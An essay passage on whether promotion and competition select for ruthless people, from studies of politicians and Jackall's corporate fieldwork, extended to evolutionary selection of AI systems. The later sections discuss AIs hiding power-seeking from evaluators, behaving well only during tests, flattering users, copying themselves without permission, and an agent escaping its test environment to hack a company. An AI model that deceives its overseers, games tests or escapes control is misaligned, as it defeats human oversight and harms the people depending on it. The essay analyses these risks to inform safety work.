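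Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) found in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* that honest students in Denmark preferred public service, while dishonest students cared more about money and chose private companies that paid better.

These studies cover ordinary public jobs, such as nursing or administration, rather than leadership, but they suggest that the same kind of person may want a post in one country and avoid it in another. An earlier note, *A Formal Model of Corruption, Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2015), explains how such a difference could sustain itself. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government job pays $30,000 and a private one $40,000. A dishonest person will choose the government job if he can collect another $15,000 in bribes, and the private one if he cannot. An honest person may accept $10,000 less to serve the public, but perhaps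 not if most of his colleagues take bribes. Corrupt and clean administrations then each keep attracting people who will keep them that way.

Comparing India and Denmark is not enough to confirm this, because they differ in much besides corruption. A German study provides some support. Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) had police applicants play games for money and found that they were more trustworthy than people who had not applied, and more willing to spend money on punishing players who did not cooperate. So a job with coercive power can attract people who want to use that power to enforce fair rules.

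In Denmark and four other countries, van de Wardt and colleagues found that less honest and humble people were more likely to have run for office. One explanation is that elected office offers things a ministry job doesn't, such as attention and a say over other people's lives. The Danish studies used very different measures, though, and nobody seems to have given the cheating task to people deciding whether to run.

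### Getting nominated

In most democracies, voters choose among candidates whom parties have already selected, as *Who Runs* (2016) points out. Parties have a reason to prefer honest candidates, because scandals damage them. But a recruiter may think a slightly unscrupulous person will cope better with campaigning.

In the five-country survey, people low in honesty-humility were more likely to say that someone had asked them to run, so recruitment did nothing to offset self-selection. This doesn't prove that recruiters prefer dishonest people. Those who want to run may attend party meetings and let others know they are available, and a vain person may remember a joking remark as an invitation. Also, only people who had never run answered this question, so the results leave out everyone who was recruited and agreed to run.

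*Lying Pays Off For Political Candidates* describes a laboratory experiment by University of Bath researchers in which volunteers competed for their own side's nomination and then faced an election. The volunteers said trustworthiness mattered to them, but the people most likely to break their promises got ahead. One possible reason is that winning is worth more to someone who doesn't intend to keep expensive promises, so he has more reason to fight for the nomination.

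In *House of Cards or West Wing*, Schumacher and Zettler (2019) gave a HEXACO personality test to 239 candidates for the Danish national parliament and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The candidates described themselves as much more honest and humble than the citizens did. Candidates with more political experience rated themselves especially high on these traits, as did women and candidates further to the right.

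This conflicts with the five-country survey, and the country can't explain the conflict, because the survey found the opposite pattern in Denmark too. Van de Wardt and colleagues suspect that politicians flatter themselves more than citizens who answer anonymously do. Candidates have practice presenting themselves as honest, and would have a lot to lose if a low score became public. The higher scores of experienced candidates fit this explanation, but it could also be that dishonest people drop out early, or that candidates become more honest with age.

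The two studies may also have covered different kinds of politicians. Most respondents in the five-country survey who had run for office had probably done so locally. If parties gradually reject less honest candidates, people low in honesty-humility could be common among council candidates but rare among parliamentary candidates. Researchers could check this by giving local candidates the same anonymous test and tracking which of them reach parliament.

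Some politicians also don't answer surveys. *Do birds of a feather flock together* (Florczak, Ludeke and colleagues, 2020) had a 53% response rate among the Danish municipal politicians contacted, which is good for busy people but leaves out nearly half. If, for example, the politicians who respond to such a survey average 0.3 standard deviations above the public on honesty and those who don't average 0.34 below it, politicians as a whole are no more honest than the public. A gap of that size between the two groups is large but not absurd, since modest, helpful people are more likely to answer a stranger's survey. It would probably not fully account for a very large difference like the one Schumacher and Zettler found, so self-flattery or a real difference would have to explain the rest.

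The selection for ability that Dal Bó and colleagues found in Sweden happened mostly after people had decided to run. Selection on honesty-humility seems to start earlier, because people who have only thought about running already differ on this trait from those who haven't. On the most worrying reading of the evidence, ambition brings in people who are drawn to status and tempted to take shortcuts, and parties then pick the more able ones.

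### What voters reward and tolerate

When asked directly, citizens say they want politicians who are more honest and humble than themselves, but votes don't clearly follow this preference. *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons* (Nai, 2019) reports a link between psychopathy ratings and votes among 122 candidates in 55 national elections, although the experts who rated the candidates already knew who had won.

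Laboratory elections avoid this problem because researchers can record what each candidate did. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups of 18 players elected six representatives to play for them in a game about contributing to a common goal. Representatives reelected after the first game had contributed less than those who lost. Players who had made selfish pledges themselves gave 71% of their votes to selfish candidates, while players who had made fair pledges gave 79% of theirs to fair ones, so voters were not simply fooled.

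A representative who contributes little leaves more for other voters' representatives to contribute, so his own voters may benefit. This reason for choosing a ruthless leader differs from the fear and uncertainty in earlier experiments. Voters may want someone who is selfish on their behalf and assume he won't turn on them. The study involved few groups, and the difference was only a tendency after the second game.

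In *(Don’t) fear the bad leader* (2025), Metz reviews earlier research and argues that many supporters follow a harmful leader because they see him as a representative of their group, and excuse his misconduct when they believe the group gains from it. In his view, they don't need to be callous or narcissistic themselves. *Dark personalities in politicians may intensify partisan hatred* (Dolan, 2025) describes an international study that fits this account. Voters who supported candidates with darker personalities felt more hostile toward their political opponents, particularly if they were devoted supporters. The study can't easily show whether spiteful candidates make their supporters more hostile or hostile voters look for spiteful candidates.

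*Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* reports four experiments in which participants learned about a fictional politician, Mr. Smith, who either lied or told the truth while he broke democratic rules. In all four, people were less tolerant of his attempts to incite the public when he lied, but lying explained only 1% to 6% of the differences in tolerance. Lying affected tolerance of his attempts to expand his own power in only one experiment, where it explained 2% of the differences. The result about expanding power matters more for the selection claim because, if it holds outside the laboratory, proving that a power-seeker lies will do little to make people object when he takes more power.

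As the title suggests, the result also depends on what people mean by honesty. Voters who consider a politician honest if he says what he feels may not care whether what he says is true. A narcissist who believes his own exaggerations could do well with these voters, while a Machiavellian would have to pretend to believe what he says.

### Spanish mayors and a coin toss

Janezic and Gallego (2020) tested the honesty of 816 Spanish mayors in a survey. They asked the mayors how interested they were in a detailed report on the results. At the end, each mayor flipped a coin in private and reported how it landed, and only those who reported heads would get the report. A mayor who wanted the report and got tails therefore had a small reason to lie, and nobody could detect the lie.

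Nobody can tell whether a particular mayor lied, because half of all honest mayors also get heads. But the researchers know how many heads to expect from the whole group. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, about 500 should get tails. If only 350 report tails, about 150 of the 500 must have lied, or 30%. In general,

share who lie when they get tails = 2 × share reporting heads − 1.

The formula assumes that nobody who got heads reports tails. It also needs a large group. With 816 honest mayors, chance alone would usually produce between 47% and 53% heads.

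Janezic and Gallego found that a large proportion of the mayors had lied. Women and men lied equally often, and members of Spain's two major parties lied more than other mayors. These results don't show that mayors are less honest than other people. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 experiments and concluded that people lie surprisingly little, but the participants could usually gain money by lying. Some people who would never lie for money might think it harmless to lie for a survey report.

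The study attracted most attention for its last result, that mayors who reported heads were more likely to win reelection. This is weak evidence that dishonesty helps at the final stage of a political career. The blog post *Honesty may still pay off in politics #2* reanalyzed the data in 2020. Across all mayors, those who reported heads were 8 percentage points more likely to be in office after the next election, but some of those no longer in office had not run again. Among the 627 who had run, the difference was 6 points, with a standard error of 4, so it could easily be due to chance. Other researchers wrote to the journal that the reported figures reflected "an absence of evidence". Janezic and Gallego replied that these researchers had found no errors and merely preferred another statistical method.

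The critics are right that the result is too fragile to support the claim, but it doesn't show that honesty helps candidates win either. The coin toss hides much of any real effect, because honest mayors who toss heads give the same report as liars. If 30% of mayors would lie, as in the hypothetical group, fewer than half of those who report heads are liars. A 6-point difference between the two groups would then mean that liars were about 13 points more likely to win than honest mayors. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 30 points. Candidates of large parties may also both lie more and win more often for reasons unrelated to lying.

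Having each person report more coin tosses would make it much easier to separate likely liars from honest people. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working* describes an experiment in which each participant reported ten tosses. Only about one honest person in a thousand would get ten heads, though researchers still can't prove that any one person lied.

Voters punish misconduct to some extent when it becomes public. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* studied government audits of Brazilian municipalities that were published before elections in some places and after them in others. Where auditors had reported two violations, publication before the election lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, or 17%. This implies a fall from about 41% to 34%, so many mayors with published violations still won.

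Muñoz, Anduiza and Gallego (2016), in *Why do voters forgive corrupt mayors*, examined three possible reasons for such results. Voters may accept some corruption from a mayor who gets things done, they may not believe the accusation, or they may think the other candidates are no less corrupt. If honest people don't run for office, this last belief may be correct, and voters who remove a corrupt mayor may elect another corrupt one.

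## Fieldwork on promotion inside large corporations

Companies rarely explain why they promoted one manager and not another. The American sociologist Robert Jackall tried to find out by asking managers. His *Moral Mazes* (1988) described how people got ahead in a textile company, a large public relations firm and a chemical company that belonged to a conglomerate. He conducted 143 interviews with managers, according to Snell's *The Context for Managerial Dilemmas* (1991). Jackall's *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009) mentions another 36 corporations that refused him full access.

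### What managers thought decided promotion

The chemical company had 25 grades, and its managers saw grade 13 as a turning point. Managers who had reached it were in the top 8.5% of management, and colleagues took their competence for granted. One manager said that people at the higher levels were all able, so an executive with a post to fill would always pick "his own guy".

An ambitious manager therefore needed a patron, a powerful executive who got him noticed and found him another job if his boss was holding him back. In return, the manager praised the patron's plans and made sure bad news never took him by surprise. The arrangement was risky because the manager's career could suffer if his patron lost a power struggle.

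Appearances mattered too. Senior managers spent 12 to 14 hours a day at the office, partly to avoid being forgotten. They rehearsed their presentations, and one executive had seen many men rise beyond their abilities after a single good presentation. They hid anger and ambition behind bland friendliness. Calling a colleague brilliant could damage him, because it usually meant he had shown off and made others uncomfortable.

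Moving on quickly also helped managers get promoted. Few companies kept track of who had caused a problem, so they could "outrun their mistakes", as Jackall puts it. For example, a plant manager might cut maintenance for two years, report excellent profits and win a promotion before the machines broke down under his successor. Contests with a single winner already reward big risks, and leaving early makes those risks less dangerous to a manager's career.

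In 1979 the conglomerate's new chief executive put a man whom Jackall calls Smith in charge of the chemical company, and Smith gave nearly every important post to former associates. The first year went well, but Smith then promised too much just before a recession. By late 1981 the company was heading for only 60% of its profit target, even with creative accounting. Smith kept his job by blaming and firing a few general managers, all from the same old division.

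Managers whom colleagues considered pushy or abrasive did badly, which fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that disagreeable people had no reliable advantage even in combative workplaces. The behavior that helped managers rise combined self-control with a readiness to use people, which looks more like Machiavellianism than open dominance. But a manager also had to defer to his bosses for decades, laugh at their jokes and let them take credit for his ideas. Someone who badly wants control over others may find that harder than someone who mainly wants money.

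### The argument that only maximizers are left

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Mazes Sequence Summary*, built on Jackall's observations to make the most direct argument that promotion produces maximizers. He starts from two features of middle management in large corporations: far too many managers want each promotion, and the people who decide think the candidates are about equally able. Mowshowitz believes that managers differ enormously in ability, but his argument only requires that their bosses think otherwise.

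When ability can't decide who gets promoted, the post goes to the candidate willing to give up the most for it. Suppose ten managers want a post and nine of them go home at six. The tenth stays until nine and gets it. Next time, all ten stay until nine, so the winner has to offer something more. A manager who refuses to make a particular sacrifice will eventually face a rival willing to make it, whether that means moving his family to another continent, choosing his friends for their usefulness, or approving a decision he thinks is wrong.

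Alliances make the competition for promotion more demanding, because managers want allies who will do whatever success requires. A colleague who might put his daughter or his conscience first is less useful, so even appearing to care about something else can lose a manager support. The surest way to look completely devoted is to become so, and Mowshowitz thinks managers who get far have taught themselves to see the competition as good in itself. They then reward people who share this attitude and punish those who don't, so after enough rounds of promotion, the people in charge are those who have given up everything else for advancement.

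Competition normally eases when some competitors leave, as when a bakery loses money and closes. But a manager's contacts, status and knowledge of the company lose most of their value if he quits, so he stays even when competing does him more harm than good. Mowshowitz calls this "super-perfect competition", and thinks even the few who become chief executive find their success unsatisfying.

If he is right, his account supports the third step of the reply about AI much better than any Dark Triad score could, because the people he describes would sacrifice anything for one goal.

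Luck is a problem for this argument, because the more luck matters, the less a contest selects for devotion. Jackall reports that success at the upper levels often seemed arbitrary to the managers themselves. Suppose success depends only on devotion and luck. If both vary equally, devotion correlates about 0.7 with success, and by the selection formula the top 1 in 1,000 would on average be about 2.4 standard deviations more devoted than the average manager. If luck varies three times as much as devotion, the correlation falls to about 0.3 and the difference falls to about 1.1 standard deviations. About one top manager in eight would then be less devoted than average, so holding something back would reduce a manager's chance of success without ruling it out.

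These managers also pursue a narrow goal. Bosses' demands for immediate results make everyone focus on the short term, as illustrated by one manager's remark, quoted in an interview, that "our horizon is today's lunch" (Laroche and Jackall, 2006). Someone who wanted as much power as possible over a lifetime would take better care of a company he hoped to run. Jackall's managers may come close to maximizing their chance of the next promotion, but that makes them less like the far-sighted agent of AI theory.

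### Managers who go fishing

Several readers of Mowshowitz's essays who knew large companies did not recognize his description. One reader's father was a middle manager at a very large American corporation. When the company asked him to relocate, his family objected and he declined. As far as the family could tell, this did him no harm, and he was later promoted. The reader argued that there are not enough extremely ambitious people to fill middle management. A company with a million employees and one manager for every ten people needs about 100,000 managers, and most of them presumably want to do their work and go home.

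This is a good objection to the claim about middle managers, but it is weaker higher up. A company needs only a few dozen top executives, and among 100,000 managers it can surely find that many who will give up almost anything. Some defenders of the argument accepted that it applies mainly to upper management, which is enough for the selection claim because that claim is about the people at the top.

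Jackall also found that some managers settled into a role they liked, stopped competing, and kept their jobs. Their ambitious colleagues called them drones and looked down on them a little, but left them alone because someone had to do the work. A manager who wants more time with his children can therefore stay for years, but he won't run the company.

Critics also doubted that managers are trapped. In the discussion of *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes*, a sympathetic critique, one critic argued that people who can change employers can escape a miserable company, and that this severely weakens the idea of super-perfect competition. But easy movement also helps managers leave their mistakes behind. Another critic pointed out that a good salary and friends at work are reasons to want to stay, so they don't show that anyone is competing at a loss.

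### Managers who judge other managers

Raymond Arnold, who once built internal software at Spotify, defended a narrower version of the argument that does not depend on super-perfect competition. He starts with a company of two people, a chief executive and a worker who makes widgets. The worker can see whether the widgets work, and the chief executive can see whether they sell. Once the company has three layers of managers between them, those in the middle layer deal only with other managers. Their bosses can't easily tell whether they are doing good work, so everyone relies on substitutes, such as projects that sound impressive.

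People who care mostly about their careers put the most effort into these substitutes. They are promoted, begin to decide who else is promoted, and favor people like themselves. New employees learn that looking useful is what counts, and later ones learn that even this standard is partly a pretense. Arnold gives an example from a company of about 500 people, where a new manager misrepresented his team's results. An employee noticed but apparently waited months to tell the manager's superior, who was too busy to act.

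Arnold expects this process to bring more sociopaths into upper management, but the mechanism he describes favors anyone who cares more about a career than about widgets. That includes plenty of moderate people, such as someone who exaggerates his results at work but refuses to miss his son's football match. Arnold's version is easier to believe than Mowshowitz's, but it gives the maximizer claim less support.

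Some of Mowshowitz's critics go further and attribute most of the politics to the difficulty of measuring performance. If a manager's decisions take five or seven years to show results and he changes jobs after three or four, nobody can promote him for those results, but people can at least see his long hours and loyalty. Jackall observed that sales managers and plant managers, whose results the company could count, were more inclined to believe that hard work led to success. Mowshowitz also thinks managers compete so desperately in part because nobody recognizes differences in skill.

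Fierce competition and poor measurement of performance can be separated as explanations, because competition can be fierce even when performance is easy to measure. Olympic swimmers give up a great deal to win, but they are ranked by their times, so they don't need a patron. Fierce competition can explain why managers sacrifice so much, while poor measurement explains why they spend so much of their effort on politics. If poor measurement is the main cause of the politics, a department with vague goals and few ambitious people should be more political than a sales team with clear targets and many ambitious people.

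Another explanation is based on how many people a leader has to please. *Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* takes it from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book on political survival. A leader who depends on three colleagues can keep them happy with private favors, but one who depends on thousands of people has to provide something that benefits them all. By this account, many layers of management do little harm if the person at the top answers to a large public. Arnold would expect trouble in the middle layers regardless. Researchers could test the two views by comparing government departments in democracies with private companies that have as many layers of management.

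### Learning to behave like a manager

Even if everyone at the top of a company behaves as Jackall described, promotion may not have selected them for it. They could have started out like everyone else and learned what the company rewarded. Jackall wrote that constant testing "breeds, selects, or elicits" certain traits in ambitious managers, which doesn't commit him to any one of these explanations.

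Jackall later put more weight on learning. In Laroche and Jackall, he says that ambitious people work out what a company wants and "make themselves into the men and women that their organizations desire". He stresses that they do so voluntarily, but adds that some people can't or won't, and that they leave or accept a fixed role. This is a form of self-selection, so learning and selection both seem to be at work. Interviews with people who have already risen can't show how much each contributes.

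Arnold's experience at Spotify shows how quickly the situation can affect someone. He discovered that a colleague in another office was building a tool that overlapped with his own. The sensible thing was to merge the projects or drop one. Arnold considered himself practical, and he was surprised by how threatened he felt and how easily he found reasons to keep his own project. Both men apparently kept working for another year, and neither tool was ever quite finished.

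The behavior managers learn at work may also not carry over to the rest of their lives. A former vice-president told Jackall that what is right in a company differs from what is right at home or in church, and that at work it is "what the guy above you wants from you". A man who follows different rules at work and at home hasn't given up his other values. Mowshowitz advises managers in such companies to quit, and assures them that they will adjust to lower pay. That advice could only help people who still want something other than promotion.

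*The Agency Vortex*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that companies tend to choose managers with a strong need for social dominance, and that this is why top managers are prone to act in their own interests. It also emphasizes that companies differ in how they select managers. To test whether companies select for this need or managers develop it on the job, researchers could measure it in management trainees and follow both those who rise and those who leave.

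### How common these companies are

Jackall's fieldwork is good evidence that patronage, self-presentation and escape from blame can decide careers, because he shows in detail how each works. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do. Kirkus Reviews (1988) called the book "longer on depth than breadth" and objected that it drew sweeping conclusions from essentially two industrial companies. The 36 refusals make it even harder to generalize. Companies with something to hide may have been more likely to refuse, but a well-run company may also have seen no point in letting a sociologist in.

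Other people's experiences vary widely. One man thought Jackall's description fit the large nonprofit where his wife was a senior manager. A vice-president there had apparently invented a program that brought in a thousandth of the expected revenue and left the whole organization about 25% short, but he kept his job. A senior engineer at a growing startup mostly saw people tailoring their proposals to the company's performance measures, with little of the scheming that Jackall described. An engineer at a very large technology company found big differences even between groups of 50 people. He suspected that competent engineers move to the better groups and then assume the whole company is like them.

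The companies Jackall studied were also traditional hierarchies. He said in Laroche and Jackall that he had not done extensive fieldwork in newly decentralized organizations, but that conversations with people who worked in them suggested personal ties might matter even more there.

Jackall also mostly recorded what managers believed about promotion, and they had reasons to believe different things. Someone who has missed a promotion may prefer to think connections decided it, while an executive vice-president at the textile company said the people who got ahead were the ones who wanted it and worked. The later careers of the Essex managers suggest that employers reward skill to some extent, but most of those managers were young and probably well below the level at which Jackall's managers thought competence stopped mattering.

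Personnel records could show whether patrons matter as much as managers think. When a senior executive dies unexpectedly, his protégés lose their patron, but their ability stays the same. If their promotions then slow compared with those of colleagues with equally good results, the patron must have been helping them.

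## Whether AI populations meet the conditions for the same selection

A company that promotes ruthless managers chooses among people who already exist, and the winners' personalities don't pass to the people it hires later. This kind of selection requires only that candidates differ in ways that affect who wins. Evolution by natural selection also requires inheritance, and it changes the population itself. AI systems could go through either process, but most of the debate about selection among them concerns evolution.

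### The three conditions

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Users left Internet Explorer for better products such as Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

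AI populations meet the first condition, variation, even though thousands of agents can be exact copies of one trained model. These copies differ only in the instructions, tools and information that people give them. Larger differences arise when developers train different models and customers adapt them. Hendrycks expects plenty of variety because an army, a corporation and someone who wants a personal assistant need different things.

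Identical copies are a problem for the selection reply. Suppose that 10% of people would abuse power, and that a new AI model has a 10% chance of being disposed to abuse it. Among 1,000 people there are about 100 potential abusers, and a contest can select them as leaders. But 1,000 copies of the model share the same disposition, so there is a 90% chance that none would abuse power and a 10% chance that all would, and choosing among them makes no difference. The reply depends on a moderate population with a few extreme members, so it applies only to agents that differ in training, or at least in what their users tell them to do.

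The second condition is easy to meet. Developers can copy a successful model perfectly, adapt it, or train the next one on its output. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses earlier data and designs. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models or agents inherit what earlier ones learned. An executive can't pass thirty years of experience on to a successor this way. An AI might also work out which ability it lacks, then find and add the code for it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

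Some AI systems clearly spread more than others, but the third condition is relevant here only if power-seeking, or a closely related trait, helps them spread. If customers choose models for speed and price, selection will produce faster and cheaper models.

Inheritance lets a small advantage build up. The formula for selection intensity then needs one more factor:

change per generation = share inherited × r × selection intensity.

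Suppose a developer makes five variants of an agent, keeps the best performer, makes five new variants of it, and so on. The best of five is about 1.2 standard deviations above average in performance. If a trait correlates 0.3 with performance and later variants fully inherit it, the trait's average rises by about 0.35 standard deviations per round, or 3.5 after ten rounds. Three rounds of human promotion that each picked one person in ten raised the trait's average by only about 1.5 standard deviations.

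The calculation assumes that every new set of variants differs as much as the first. If the developer instead penalizes the trait, so that the correlation is −0.3, ten rounds lower the average by 3.5 standard deviations. Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether that correlation is positive or negative.

### What promotion means for an AI

An AI system can gain influence when a developer deploys it more widely, or when a customer gives it more permissions, lets it direct other agents, or has it help build later models. Hendrycks expects companies to give AIs access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire employees, because an agent with a vague task, such as planning a marketing campaign, can do more with that access and power. He thinks people will check the agents' work carefully at first, then stop after months without a serious mistake.

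The last kind of promotion has no close human counterpart. A president can groom a successor but can't decide what the successor's personality will be. An AI that chooses the training data for the next model might be able to decide that model's personality, so a single bad promotion could affect every later generation.

Agents usually don't apply for these positions, but they can ask for more access and say they need it to finish the job. If busy customers approve most of these requests, the agents that ask most often will end up with the most access, whatever their reasons for asking.

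### Why competition might favor selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armies makes the correlation positive. In his main example, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while some less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. Agents told only to avoid getting caught can do everything the others can, and occasionally something more profitable. Companies that use such agents grow, and their rivals imitate them or lose business. Governments that fear falling behind other countries face the same pressure. Hendrycks expects that after many generations the most influential agents will be deceptive and power-seeking and have weak moral constraints.

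He calls these agents selfish, meaning only that they spread at the expense of others. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, though it bears them no ill will. An AI could likewise spread because people find it inconvenient to switch off, or because it seems more useful than it is. The human evidence fairly well supports the idea that seeming useful can be enough. The Amsterdam students rated narcissistic leaders as effective even when their groups did worse, and supervisors seem to reward employees who act as if they already had power.

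The example about the law is less convincing. Suppose an illegal trick earns $10,000 and brings a fine of $400,000 if anyone discovers it. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected fine is $4,000 and the trick pays. At 5%, the expected fine is $20,000, and a selfish buyer would prefer an agent that obeys the law. Discovery is also more likely when many identical copies use the trick. If 1,000 copies each use it once, with a 1% chance of discovery each time, somebody will almost certainly notice. Unlike a dishonest manager, the copies share a reputation, so the scandal will affect all of them.

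Hendrycks also thinks competition has already made AI less safe. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Modern systems learn from data, and their developers don't fully understand how they work. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but not that the resulting systems are selfish, since an opaque system can have harmless aims.

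### Human choice as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Poodles meet the conditions as well as wolves do, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. People also often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore think that whether selfishness evolves depends on who controls reproduction. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; it wasn't the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed with other language models in the wild.

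Their argument adds selection to LeCun's point that designers decide which drives an AI has. *Instrumental succession* similarly objects that much speculation about AI treats engineered systems like organisms that evolved to reproduce.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition needn't make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could choose whichever AI kills most effectively.

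Airline safety is good evidence that competition doesn't always erode safety, but plane crashes are public and kill paying customers, whereas a customer may never notice that an agent has gained extra permissions by flattering him. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has so many uses that regulators can't easily list the ways it might fail, and that engineers don't understand its inner workings as they understand an aircraft's. They reply that breeders didn't understand genetics either, but add that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

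The research on human leaders suggests a more basic problem with the domestication argument. Voters, boards and supervisors also choose deliberately, yet they seem to favor narcissists slightly, probably because they rely on impressions. Human control therefore favors docility only if the people in control can recognize power-seeking and object to it. A dog breeder lives with his dogs and soon learns which ones bite, but someone who buys an AI agent mostly sees finished work. The buyer's position is closer to that of an executive who meets a manager for an hour a month.

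Hendrycks raises the possibility that an AI could understand how people select it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to the claim that evolution will make AI selfish, but it is less relevant to promotion, because a contest can favor agents with a trait no matter how they acquired it. If training produces a few variants that seek power and hide it well, customers may promote them even if the trait didn't evolve over many generations.

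Boudry and Friederich concede that they would expect the drives Hendrycks fears, including resistance to being switched off, if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. Such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that breed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich think this could happen through human error or because someone deliberately sets up such a competition.

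### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI capable of true Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish two scenarios in their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. In the "breeder" scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" one, success depends on an open environment and human control erodes. Cheating and parasitism then appear even in very simple systems, such as Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time.

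Boudry published a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, in the same journal. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. He defended his view in a longer essay, and the three published a reply in July.

They disagree, for example, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions produce further versions. Müller and his coauthors see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that its human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that this is breeding, but breeders who select only on test scores will also keep any trait that happens to raise the scores, including traits they don't want.

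A more important disagreement is about intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that farmers bred animals for traits that don't affect human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence because a chess program can only choose chess moves. However, the center also says that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, so breeders can evidently improve control along with other traits if they care enough about it.

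AI developers may not care enough about control if it makes their product less useful. An agent that asks for permission before every step is easy to supervise but slow. If customers prefer an agent that asks only twice a day, they are selecting for independence, though none of them wants an AI that seeks power.

Müller and his coauthors also object that no single breeder controls how AIs develop. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and some people will select for the ability to hold users' attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AIs will develop the same bad character. This would be reassuring if users wanted very different things from AI agents, as shepherds and hunters did from dogs, but most users want their tasks done. If access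 to money, data and other agents helps with nearly any task, users choosing independently could still favor agents that acquire these resources.

Boudry adds that the harm in such cases comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes. That is a good reason to blame the companies, but a manipulative agent would have just as much influence whether a company or blind evolution had selected it.

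### Testing before release

Developers can examine an AI more thoroughly than a board can examine a candidate for chief executive. They can put one copy through thousands of staged temptations, erase its memory after each, and apply what they learn to every other copy. A human candidate would remember each test and might guess the purpose of the next. The advantage is smaller if an AI can recognize tests, because it may then behave well only during them.

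Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, doubt that such testing is enough even when humans control reproduction. They expect that as AI grows more complex, developers will have to judge it by its behavior rather than its inner workings, and behavioral tests can miss rare disasters. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. It has a 99% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests. If customers then give its copies ten million tasks a day, they will do serious harm about 100 times a day.

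Boudry later responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by behavior and appearance. But a dog with a rare vicious streak can only bite people nearby, and its littermates may not share the flaw, whereas exact copies of an AI share its hidden flaws as well as its useful skills.

Müller and colleagues think deception could give AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry says the models only appear to deceive, because they learn from human writing and produce lies where a story would contain them. A gene's future numbers depend on its effects, but in his view a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

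This isn't quite true if developers decide which versions to keep partly by how much users like them. A version that flatters users or hides its mistakes could score well and become the basis for the next one. Boudry's better argument is that companies retrain models when they discover deception, which makes it less likely to spread, though this doesn't apply to deception they miss.

Boudry also thinks that existing AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and that language models would "just sit there" forever if nobody asked them anything. This describes chatbots better than agents that work on a task for days. Readers of his essay cited a recent incident in which an agent system running OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that an agent can take a great deal of unauthorized control without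 an evolved drive to dominate, though it doesn't prove that the system had a lasting wish for power.

### If AI systems copy themselves

Müller and colleagues suggest that the ecosystem scenario may be near, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves onto other computers without permission. They grant that this ability didn't evolve, but think it could allow evolution to begin. Attempts to stop such systems could then make them harder to stop, because the copies best at avoiding controls would survive, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

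Boudry accepts this argument and thinks self-copying AI will probably get loose at some point. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans did wipe out several species of large animals, but Boudry thinks we would have well-behaved AIs on our side against the feral ones. This assumes breeding will have kept those AIs well-behaved, which his critics doubt.

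In practice the two sides want similar rules. Müller and his coauthors want complete, centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that regulators would need a way to measure when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require such controls. It proposes assessing both the model and the whole system around it.

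### Human dictators and AI systems that seize power

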